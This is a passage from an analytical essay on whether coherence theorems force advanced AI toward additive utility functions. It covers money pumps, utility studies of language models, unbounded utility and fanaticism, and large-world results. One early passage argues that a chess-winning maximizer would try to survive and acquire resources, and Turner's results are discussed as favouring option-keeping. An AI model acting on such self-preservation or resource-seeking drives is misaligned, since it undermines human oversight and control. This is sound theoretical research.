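Bales concludes from constructions like Shah's that we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility unless we also know something about its utility function. Even an agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple maximizes some utility function.

The theorem restricts behaviour so little because most of its content is about lotteries. In a world without chance, it requires only a complete and transitive ranking. When there is chance, it provides a very compact description of an agent's preferences. Five numbers are enough to rank the infinitely many lotteries over five outcomes, but those numbers can have any values.

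Bales gives a more informative example, a utility function that assigns 1 to every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, and is therefore additive over games. We could predict that an AI with this function would try to survive and acquire resources, since both would help it win more games. The prediction comes from what the function is about. An AI that instead scored 1 for every different opening it had won with would also have reasons to survive and acquire resources, but it would want variety.

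The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions an earlier step, the claim that a capable AI must have a utility function at all. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about trades or losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they aren't theorems, and they rest on assumptions that could be false.

Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Suppose an agent can't compare a hundred libraries with an even split of libraries and workshops, even when $1 is added to either. If it starts with the libraries and $1, it might swap them for the split, then swap the split for the libraries without the $1, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Here it would keep the split, which doesn't go against its preferences because it doesn't prefer the libraries without the $1 to the split.

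Under this policy, an agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available, so anyone who accepts decision-tree separability will object to it. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. If Thornley is right, a capable agent might have no settled preference between a varied building and a uniform one, and coherence would restrict it even less than the four axioms do.

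### Pressure to become consistent

Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas we usually want to know what is likely. Coherence could make some behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible. She also argued that an agent has to be coherent given the preferences it actually has, and that it isn't enough for an observer to find a utility function that fits what it does.

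In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. An observer could suppose that the assistant values accepting salespeople's offers. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs these wants differently each time, it has a reason to change, because it is wasting money it would rather keep.

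Grace expects such changes to be modest. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to perform one exact sequence of twitches. The more coherent agent would waste less and so pursue its original goals more effectively, much as two people who want to go to different places get further if they stop swapping drivers. She adds that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

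The argument is plausible, but it doesn't favour additive utility. Grace says that an agent faces no obvious pressure to change if it consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. An agent that consistently values the first workshop in a building more than the fiftieth is in the same position. If its price for variety wavered between $10 and $15, the pressure might fix the price at $12, but wouldn't push it to zero. Grace also notes, in setting out Shah's view, that rationality doesn't require anyone to care about the units we can divide a situation into.

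Others expect training to discourage a preference that the axioms allow, such as going round in circles for its own sake, because developers reward AI systems for results. This expectation is reasonable, but it rests on facts about training rather than on the axioms. Training would discourage variety only if varied results received lower scores.

In the forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod doubts that intelligent systems end up with one fixed utility function over states of the world. Evolution favoured play, fear and friendship in mammals because they helped with survival and reproduction, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake, and how much each matters depends on the situation. DragonGod quotes the AI researcher Alex Turner, who regards utility as a measuring stick that keeps different wants from interfering with one another. Turner denies that using it means "I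 instantly gain space-time-additive preferences about dogs and diamonds". A commenter replied that agents with such mixed values could still build a separate AI that scored every plan by a single goal. That may be so, but the single goal could be to produce a varied world.

### Utility over final states

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that coherence does constrain behaviour once we specify what utility is about. In their toy theorem, an agent moves between states in a deterministic world, and only the final state has value. If an agent behaving optimally picks x over y in one situation and y over x in another at the same time step, the final states it reaches through x and y must be equally good. When such equalities link all the final states, the behaviour can be optimal only for an agent that is indifferent among them.

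Three hypothetical robots can each turn any building into any other. The first leaves every building as it finds it. It keeps a hundred libraries when it could have had a hundred workshops, and vice versa. If only the final building matters, these choices make sense only if the robot values all buildings equally. The second robot turns every building into a hundred libraries, and the third turns every building into fifty libraries and fifty workshops. Both behave consistently. The third robot's choices fit a utility function that assigns 1 to every building with an even split and 0 to the rest.

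Under the theorem, the robot that leaves things alone is therefore incoherent, but the one that values variety is not. The first robot might care about preserving what is already there, but that is a preference about histories, which Wentworth and Lorell exclude. Their proof would fail if each building carried a plaque describing its past, because the robot could then never reach the same final state by two routes. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of the world, and it doesn't carry over to agents that are uncertain about where they are.

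Turner reached a related result by taking a set of outcomes with different utilities, reassigning those utilities in every possible order, and counting what most of the resulting agents would do. Suppose a robot must enter one of two tunnels and then pull one of three levers. In the left tunnel, the levers do nothing, so the site stays empty. In the right tunnel, one lever builds a library, another builds a workshop, and the third builds a music room.

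If utility depends on what stands on the site at the end, there are four outcomes and 24 ways to assign the utilities. In 18 of them, the robot reaches its favourite outcome through the right tunnel, so three quarters of these agents go right, which keeps their options open. If utility depends on the whole sequence of actions and observations, there are six outcomes, three for each tunnel, and only half of the agents go right. Turner's general result is that, in the kinds of environment his theorems cover, coherent preferences over states tend to favour keeping options open, but that we can't predict anything from coherence over action-observation histories.

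### From states to parts

Coherence constrains an agent more when utility depends only on final states rather than whole histories, but a final state can still contain a hundred different things. To conclude that the agent prefers uniformity, we also have to assume that its utility depends on each part of the state separately. Neither the toy theorem nor Turner's result includes this second restriction.

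| What utility depends on | Can it favour twitching for its own sake? | Can it favour a new dish each day? | Can it favour fifty libraries and fifty workshops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The final state | Only if twitches leave traces | Only if dinners leave traces | Yes |
| Each room of the final state, scored separately by the same rule | No | No | No |

The first step does exclude some kinds of variety. An agent that cares only about the final state can't want a sequence of different dinners unless something records them, such as a list of dishes in an enlarged state. But variety among things that exist at the same time is a feature of the state, like the number of rooms in a building, so the agent can want it.

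Turner's method of counting doesn't favour uniformity either. If we shuffle utilities over all the ways to furnish the hundred rooms, the favourite will almost always be a mixed building, as it was when we assigned utilities at random. The restriction to states therefore can't be what makes maximizers prefer uniform outcomes. This isn't evidence that most agents value variety, because the typical agent would favour one arbitrary arrangement, and not because it is mixed.

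Writing a state's utility as a sum over its parts requires an extra condition, whatever the parts are. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) allows utility to depend on what would have happened under decisions the agent didn't make. A doctor with such a utility function might care whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. To write utility as a sum with one term for each decision, the paper assumes that the agent cares only about the chances of each decision's result taken separately. This is the condition in Fishburn's theorem, and the doctor violates it.

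### Whether simpler utility functions are additive

Simplicity might also give a reason to expect additivity. Bales suggests that advanced AIs may tend to have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute or because successful agents are generally biased towards simplicity. Shah similarly expects any utility function that an AI represents explicitly to be relatively simple. A defender of uniformity could add that nothing is simpler than scoring each part and adding up the scores.

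Simplicity rules out most utility functions, but plenty of simple ones favour variety. With three furnishings and a hundred rooms, a function that assigns an unrelated number to every building requires 3¹⁰⁰ numbers, while a sum with one scoring rule for all the rooms requires three. The function 10√a + 9√b uses the same two numbers as 10a + 9b and adds only two square roots. A function that counts the different kinds of room requires no scores.

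The additive function may still be slightly shorter, but how much shorter depends on the language we write it in. If we can translate between two programming languages, a function's shortest description in one is longer than its shortest description in the other by at most the length of the translator. A table listing the right twitch for every possible history is astronomically long in any practical language. The difference between 10a + 9b and 10√a + 9√b is only a few symbols, so a change of language could easily reverse it.

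Sums are also easy to maximize. An agent with utility 10a + 9b compares a library with a workshop once and then builds a hundred libraries. If every room could interact with every other in its own way, the agent might have to check all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) arrangements of the two furnishings. But an agent with utility 10√a + 9√b can add rooms one at a time, always choosing the kind that adds more utility. This finds the best split in a hundred comparisons, because each new room of a kind adds less than the one before. Limited computation is therefore a reason to avoid complicated interactions, but hardly a reason to avoid diminishing returns.

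The argument from learning is more persuasive. Suppose an AI learns what buildings are worth from examples with only one room. A library scores 10 and a workshop 9, which fits both 10a + 9b and 10√a + 9√b, where a and b are the numbers of libraries and workshops. An AI with a bias towards simplicity might settle on the first function and apply it to buildings with a hundred rooms. But a single example with two rooms would separate the two functions, since two libraries are worth 20 on the first and about 14 on the second. The argument from simplicity to additivity is therefore strongest when an AI has learned its values from things scored one at a time, which depends on its training and not on the axioms.

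### Whether language models have utility functions

Bales also suggests studying current AI systems, on the assumption that later ones will descend from them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and asked which outcome each model preferred. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

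They then fitted a utility with some random variation to every outcome. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

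The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utility Mazeika and colleagues fitted to a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Later work has repeated the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case. But the paper also found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

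*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses a study by Ren and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of utility to choices between pairs of experiences. They also located a zero point so that they could call an experience good or bad, not just better or worse than another. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no natural zero, but adding up a varying number of experiences requires one, because otherwise it is unclear whether one more experience raises the total.

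A good fit between a utility function and a model's choices may show less than it seems to, because we can find utilities for one menu whatever the model does, as in Shah's construction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, its choice always follows a standard formula from economics, with the model's internal scores for the answers serving as utilities. We learn more by testing whether the utilities stay the same when irrelevant details change. The paper found that models could be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still be affected by such details.

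In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the 2025 result more directly. They took outcomes from its list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every rung with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times. A model with coherent values should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one against the same statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement formed a series, giving 3,000 series per model, and a series failed if the model's preference dropped at any rung.

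Across 16 model configurations, the pass rate for the series averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not generally do better. Reasoning before answering raised the GPT-5.4 models' pass rates by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

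The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a drop, only about 61% of ladders would pass. So one utility function can predict most of a model's choices even when many ladders contain a drop. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation. It collected choices between every pair of items in four sets, including jokes and moral dilemmas, and found that several rankings predicted the choices better than one. A model that switches between rankings could look fairly consistent overall without having a single utility function.

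### Whether value rises in proportion to quantity

These results are about how consistently models choose. Whether a model would want a hundred of the same thing depends more on how much value it gives to each additional one. Mazeika and colleagues studied this with outcomes such as different numbers of lives saved or amounts of wellbeing. They found that a logarithmic curve often fitted very well:

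U(N) = a ln N + b

On this curve, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. If a model valued libraries and workshops this way, with a = 10 for libraries and a = 9 for workshops, and added the two utilities, its favourite building would have 53 libraries and 47 workshops.

But the study doesn't show that models would choose such mixtures. The researchers measured each good separately, so we don't know how a model values two goods together, and they left out goods that the curve fitted poorly. The scale of these utilities comes from how reliably a model chooses one amount over another. If it chooses 20 over 10 about as reliably as 200 over 100, the fitted curve will look logarithmic, even if the model would gamble as though every unit were worth the same.

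Ajayi and colleagues are little help here because they excluded the most relevant outcomes. They dropped books, films and games on the ground that these give diminishing returns on time. They also dropped many outcomes that they could strengthen only by increasing a quantity.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They described the ratings as a power of the amount. An exponent of 1 means ratings rise in proportion to the money, and a smaller exponent means they rise more slowly.

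When nine of the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of these models rated all the amounts together, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. With an exponent of 0.2, a £10 win gets about 1.6 times the rating of a £1 win, and with 0.98 it gets about 9.5 times the rating. A similar experiment with stock prices gave the same pattern. So whether a model's ratings are proportional to quantity depends on whether it considers the amounts one at a time.

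Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average and at most 10% of the time when it paid less, so they valued money almost in proportion to the amount. The other four did so less reliably. But these stakes are small, and even a cautious person has little reason to be risk-averse about £12. Larger financial decisions may be different. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that, when choosing portfolios, models required a higher average return to take on more risk.

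Money is also a poor test of whether a model values variety, because someone can want every pound equally and still spend the pounds on a hundred different things. A better test would offer the model whole collections, such as a hundred libraries, a hundred workshops or fifty of each, and ensure that it knew what each was worth, so that it had no reason to hedge. Researchers could also use the lunch example, offering the model a choice between a coin toss that gives AA or BB and one that gives AB or BA. A model that preferred the second toss would not have additive utility, even if a single utility function predicted every choice it made.

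## Very large worlds and unlimited utility

If an agent values each additional library as much as the last, and there could be any number of libraries, its utility has no upper limit. This doesn't violate the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are about lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But it conflicts with natural extensions of those axioms to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, so some philosophers think that a coherent agent's utility must have a limit. The additive view seems to get support from a different result about scale, which is that when most of the world is beyond an agent's influence, even an agent that values variety may choose almost exactly as if it were adding up the parts.

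### A gamble better than all its prizes

An agent tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the agent gets 2ⁿ libraries, so it has a ½ chance of 2 libraries, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble. If each library is worth 1 unit of utility, every possible prize contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows that no prize could be exactly as good as this gamble. Suppose we cut the gamble off after n tosses, so that the agent gets nothing if heads hasn't come up by then. The shortened gamble is worth n libraries. The full gamble is better, because it never pays less and sometimes pays more. Since this is true for every n, the full gamble is better than any finite number of libraries. But it only ever pays a finite number, so it is better than every prize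 it can pay.

This conflicts with an extension of the independence axiom that Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence. Under this axiom, a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes must improve if we replace each prize with something the agent likes better. Suppose we replace each prize in the St Petersburg gamble with a ticket for another St Petersburg gamble. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the original. But the new lottery gives the agent a St Petersburg gamble whatever happens, so it is no better than the original.

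An agent with such preferences can lose money. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. Someone across town offers her $100 and a ticket to a second gamble, which depends on different tosses, in exchange for her ticket. Lin pays $50 for the ride. When she arrives, she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had won. Planning ahead would keep her from making this trip, but in another version it leads her to pay $50 to avoid hearing how her own ticket did.

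If losses can be unlimited too, Countable Independence leads to a direct contradiction. Suppose the kth outcome of a lottery has probability 1/2ᵏ and utility k × 2ᵏ, with a minus sign when k is even. The outcomes contribute 1, −2, 3, −4, 5 and so on to the expected utility. We can group them in two ways:

- 1, (−2 + 3), (−4 + 5), … makes the lottery a mixture of good lotteries, each contributing 1.
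- (1 − 2), (3 − 4), (5 − 6), … makes it a mixture of bad lotteries, each contributing −1.

Paul Christiano's 2022 post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that unlimited utility conflicts with principles of this kind, because the same lottery would have to be both better and worse than an outcome with utility 0.

None of this can happen if utility has an upper and a lower limit, because every lottery then has a finite expected utility. Russell and Isaacs point out that an agent could also avoid these problems by treating one good as infinitely more important than another, as long as the value at each level of importance had a limit. But such an agent would violate continuity. If an agent satisfies the four original axioms and Countable Independence for all lotteries of this kind, its utility must have an upper and a lower limit.

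One way to keep unlimited utility is to exclude the troublesome lotteries. A commenter on Christiano's post finds unlimited utility acceptable when extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite. Wakker's (1993) *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* extends the standard theorems to such cases, including normally distributed payoffs. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms for a similar purpose.

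An agent that is certain it can never fill more than a billion galaxies also avoids the problem, since there is a highest total it can reach. It has to be certain, because if it thinks there is a one in a million chance that someone will offer it a real St Petersburg gamble, its expected utility is infinite.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Unlimited utility has strange consequences even without infinite lotteries. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one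 chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

If each swap is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it prefers a small chance of a large enough prize to a sure thing, however good the sure thing and however small the chance. They call it timid if it sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of winning, no matter how much larger the prize. Any theory has to be reckless, timid or non-transitive. An expected-utility maximizer is reckless if the utility of the prizes has no upper limit, and timid if it has one.

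An agent that values every year equally takes all 50,000 swaps, because each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. An agent with a limit stops at some point, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that this has costs too. Suppose utility can never exceed 1, and a world with a certain large number of good lives, n, already has a utility of 0.999. There is an even chance that a distant galaxy contains n good lives, and otherwise it is empty. The agent can choose between two plans:

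- The first creates n lives here with probability 1 in 1,000, in a case where the distant galaxy is empty. It adds 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, to expected utility.
- The second creates a trillion times as many lives here whenever the distant galaxy is full. It adds at most ½ × 0.001 = 0.0005.

The agent chooses the first plan, although the second has a 500 times greater chance of creating a trillion times as many lives. It does so only because of what might be happening in a galaxy it can't affect. This resembles the problem of the ancient Egyptians, but the effect is much more extreme.

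A limit also makes an agent very cautious about large gains. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the agent won't accept one more second of misery on tails to raise the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ years. Russell and Isaacs quote a similar objection from the philosopher Vann McGee. If the value of a person's future has a limit, they would trade a thousand years of happiness, starting at some distant date, for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find their own case for a limit strong, but examples like these leave them unsure what to think.

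### Fanaticism and separability

The example of the distant galaxy suggests an argument from separability to recklessness, which is called fanaticism in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021). Suppose the agent's preferences are separable, so that its ranking of gambles here doesn't depend on which gamble is taking place in a distant galaxy. A chance p of N lives here is clearly better than a much smaller chance q of n lives, where N is much larger than n. Now add a distant galaxy that contains n lives in exactly the cases where the first gamble pays. The first option becomes a chance p of n + N lives, and the second becomes a chance p + q of n lives. By separability, the first must still be better. The agent must therefore accept a slightly lower probability of a much larger number of lives, which is the trade the devil offers at every step.

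However, Russell shows that separability for gambles can lead to a contradiction when the gambles have infinitely many outcomes. Let n be the number of tosses it takes to get heads, and toss one extra coin. Three gambles pay the following numbers of libraries:

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |

W is the St Petersburg gamble, with a ½ chance of 2 libraries, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each have the same probabilities but one library fewer in each prize, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always yield exactly as many libraries as two copies of W. If only the number of libraries matters, the agent would have to prefer one arrangement to another that is equally good in every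 case.

The mathematics comes from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. Besides separability, Russell's argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Few decision theorists reject this. An agent that wants to add up an unlimited number of parts therefore has a problem with separability, which was supposed to justify the addition. It can still keep separability for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell finds that restricted versions of separability, combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere, support fanaticism.

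The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument about uncertainty. Suppose an agent refuses a long shot, and would still refuse it if it knew exactly how much value there had been in the ancient Indus Valley, whatever the amount. In fact, the agent is extremely uncertain about that amount. With the right kind of uncertainty, adding the unknown amount to both options gives the long shot a better chance of reaching any given total, so the agent should take it. But the agent knows it would refuse the long shot if it studied the Indus Valley first, whatever it found.

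An agent with limited utility could reply that its choice does depend on the Indus Valley, because what happened there affects how close the world is to the limit. This reply avoids the inconsistency by accepting the kind of dependence that Beckstead and Thomas find strange. Russell objects that the principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. The principle is roughly that you should already prefer what you know you would prefer after learning more. Lin violates it when she sets out to swap her ticket, because she would refuse the swap whatever she learned about the other ticket.

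### Limits and variety

If utility has a limit, additional copies of a library must eventually add less and less utility, or none at all, but the agent may still want only libraries. For example, suppose *a* libraries and *b* workshops have a total value of *T* = 10*a* + 9*b*. The utility function *T* / (*T* + 1,000) never reaches 1, but it still favours a hundred libraries, as the square root of *T* does.

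Utility can be both additive and bounded. An agent might count the first room at half its value, the second at a quarter, the third at an eighth, and so on. The total then never exceeds the value of one library, however many rooms there are. The agent still values a library most in every room, so it builds only libraries.

The agent does choose a mixture if each kind of thing has its own limit:

U = 10a / (a + 10) + 9b / (b + 10)

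Libraries can now contribute at most 10 and workshops at most 9, however many there are. With a hundred rooms, the best building has 52 libraries and 48 workshops, for a utility of about 15.8, compared with 9.1 for a hundred libraries.

An agent can also value variety and have unlimited utility. The function 10√a + 9√b favours a mixture but has no upper limit. To recreate the St Petersburg gamble, we only have to make the prizes grow faster. If the agent gets 4ⁿ libraries with probability 1/2ⁿ, each prize contributes 10 × 2ⁿ / 2ⁿ = 10 to expected utility, and the sum is infinite again. Countable Independence is therefore just as much a problem for this agent as for one that adds up the rooms.

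### A small agent in a large world

So far, the agent with utility 10√a + 9√b has started with empty rooms. Suppose instead that there are already a million As and a million Bs that the agent can't change, and that it can add a hundred things. The table gives the increase in utility for three choices. The last column gives the increase if there are already two million As.

| The agent adds | One million As and one million Bs exist | Two million As and one million Bs exist |
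|---|---|---|
| 100 As | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| 50 As and 50 Bs | 0.475 | 0.402 |
| 100 Bs | 0.450 | 0.450 |

In the first case the agent adds only As, and in the second only Bs. The same agent chose 55 As and 45 Bs when nothing else existed. Its preferences haven't changed, but a hundred more As now make so little difference to the number of As that the last one is worth almost as much as the first. If the agent adds x As and y Bs to a large world with a As and b Bs, its utility rises by about

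5x/√a + 4.5y/√b

Since a and b are fixed, each A and each B adds a constant value to this sum. The agent adds only As if the world has fewer than 100 As for every 81 Bs, and only Bs if it has more than 100.

When two million As exist, the agent fills all its own rooms with Bs, so the rooms are uniform but make the world more varied. An observer who saw only those rooms might conclude that the agent liked Bs best and didn't care about variety. When there are a million of each, the agent adds As, which makes the numbers slightly less equal, because its favourite mixture contains more As than Bs.

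Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for theories about the value of populations. One is the average view that Parfit criticized. If the unaffected population has average welfare c, then adding a group with average welfare m changes the overall average by

(size of group) × (m − c) / (size of group + size of unaffected population)

When the unaffected population is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every group we might add. The average view therefore gives almost the same ranking as adding up how far each new life is above or below c.

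A large background population can reverse the average view's verdicts. Tarsney and Thomas start with ten billion people at level 1, and compare raising all of them to level 2 with creating new people at level 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising the existing people is always better on the average view, because it brings the average to 2, while creating new people can never bring it up to 1.5, however many are created. Now suppose there are also 10²⁰ animals, past or distant, with an average welfare of 0. Creating 10¹⁷ new people then raises the average about 15 million times as much as helping the existing ones.

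Theories that value equality can also become nearly additive. Tarsney and Thomas show this for theories that subtract a penalty for inequality, if the penalty changes smoothly with the proportion of people at each welfare level and those proportions are fixed in the unaffected population. An exception is a theory that multiplies the worst-off person's welfare by some β less than 1, the next person's by β², the next by β³ and so on. As the unaffected population grows, this theory gives more and more priority to the worse off among those we can affect, and no fixed sum reproduces its ranking.

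### When the large-world result applies

The background must be large compared with everything the agent might change. If utility is 10√a + 9√b, an agent with a hundred rooms will build only As when about 430 As and 430 Bs already exist. But if a million of each exist and the agent can add another million things, its best choice is to add about 657,000 As and 343,000 Bs.

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the same condition with the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a future population of 10¹⁷ people at level 2. They ask how much welfare ten billion people at level 1 should give up to reduce the risk. The initial probability of catastrophe is one half, and the background population has an average welfare of 0. On the additive view, the ten billion should give up 2% of their welfare for a reduction of one in a billion. The average view gives nearly the same answer if the background population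 contains 10²⁰ individuals. If it contains 10¹³, a thousand times the present population but much smaller than the future one, they should give up only 0.0004%.

The background must also contain plenty of each kind of thing. Suppose the agent's utility also includes a term 8√c for music rooms, and none exist. The first music room adds 8, whereas another A adds about 0.005 when there are already a million. The second music room adds only about 3.3, so their value isn't constant. If a fourth kind of room is missing too, the agent will probably build some of each. An agent that only counts kinds of room is also an exception, because the first room of a new kind adds 1 and the second adds nothing, however large the world is.

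An agent that is uncertain about the background may still add only one kind of thing. If it thinks the two cases in the table are equally likely, its expected utility rises by about 0.427 if it adds 100 As, 0.438 if it adds 50 of each, and 0.450 if it adds 100 Bs, so it adds only Bs. In each case, the gain is almost the sum of separate contributions from the things added, so the expected gain is too.

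Whether the real background is large enough depends on what the agent values and how much it can affect. For welfare, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. They also note that the whole universe is probably at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilizations are common, even one that filled its reachable region could be small compared with the rest. But nobody knows whether other civilizations exist, or whether they contain what a particular agent wants.

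An agent that cares about variety only within a region, such as a galaxy, would avoid the result if it could fill most of that region. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a different restriction, under which an agent counts only its causal future, or everything it could still affect. They object that what counts then changes over time, so agents with the same values can work against each other.

In their example, two agents both want the highest average welfare in their own causal futures. The first can create one person at level 0, who will die before the second agent chooses, or one person at level −1, who will live later. The second agent can then create three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If the first agent creates the person at level 0, the second will ignore that person and create the one at level 6, for an average of 3 from the first agent's point of view. If the first agent creates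 the person at level −1, the second will create the three at level 5 to bring the average up, for an average of 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the person at level −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at level 0 followed by the three at level 5 to this outcome, since that gives an average of 3.75 for the first agent and 5 for the second.

Someone who controls part of the background can also influence an agent with non-additive values. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Andromeda galaxy want to maximize total welfare, while people in the Milky Way care about the average. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of animals with welfare close to 0 and send proof to the Milky Way, where people would then act almost as if they cared about the total. Similarly, a neighbour who wanted the agent to build only Bs could build an extra million As where the agent couldn't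 remove them. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a weighty reason to reject non-additive values, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way. The agent that values variety isn't choosing badly by its own standards when it responds, because another B is worth more to it in a world with so many As.
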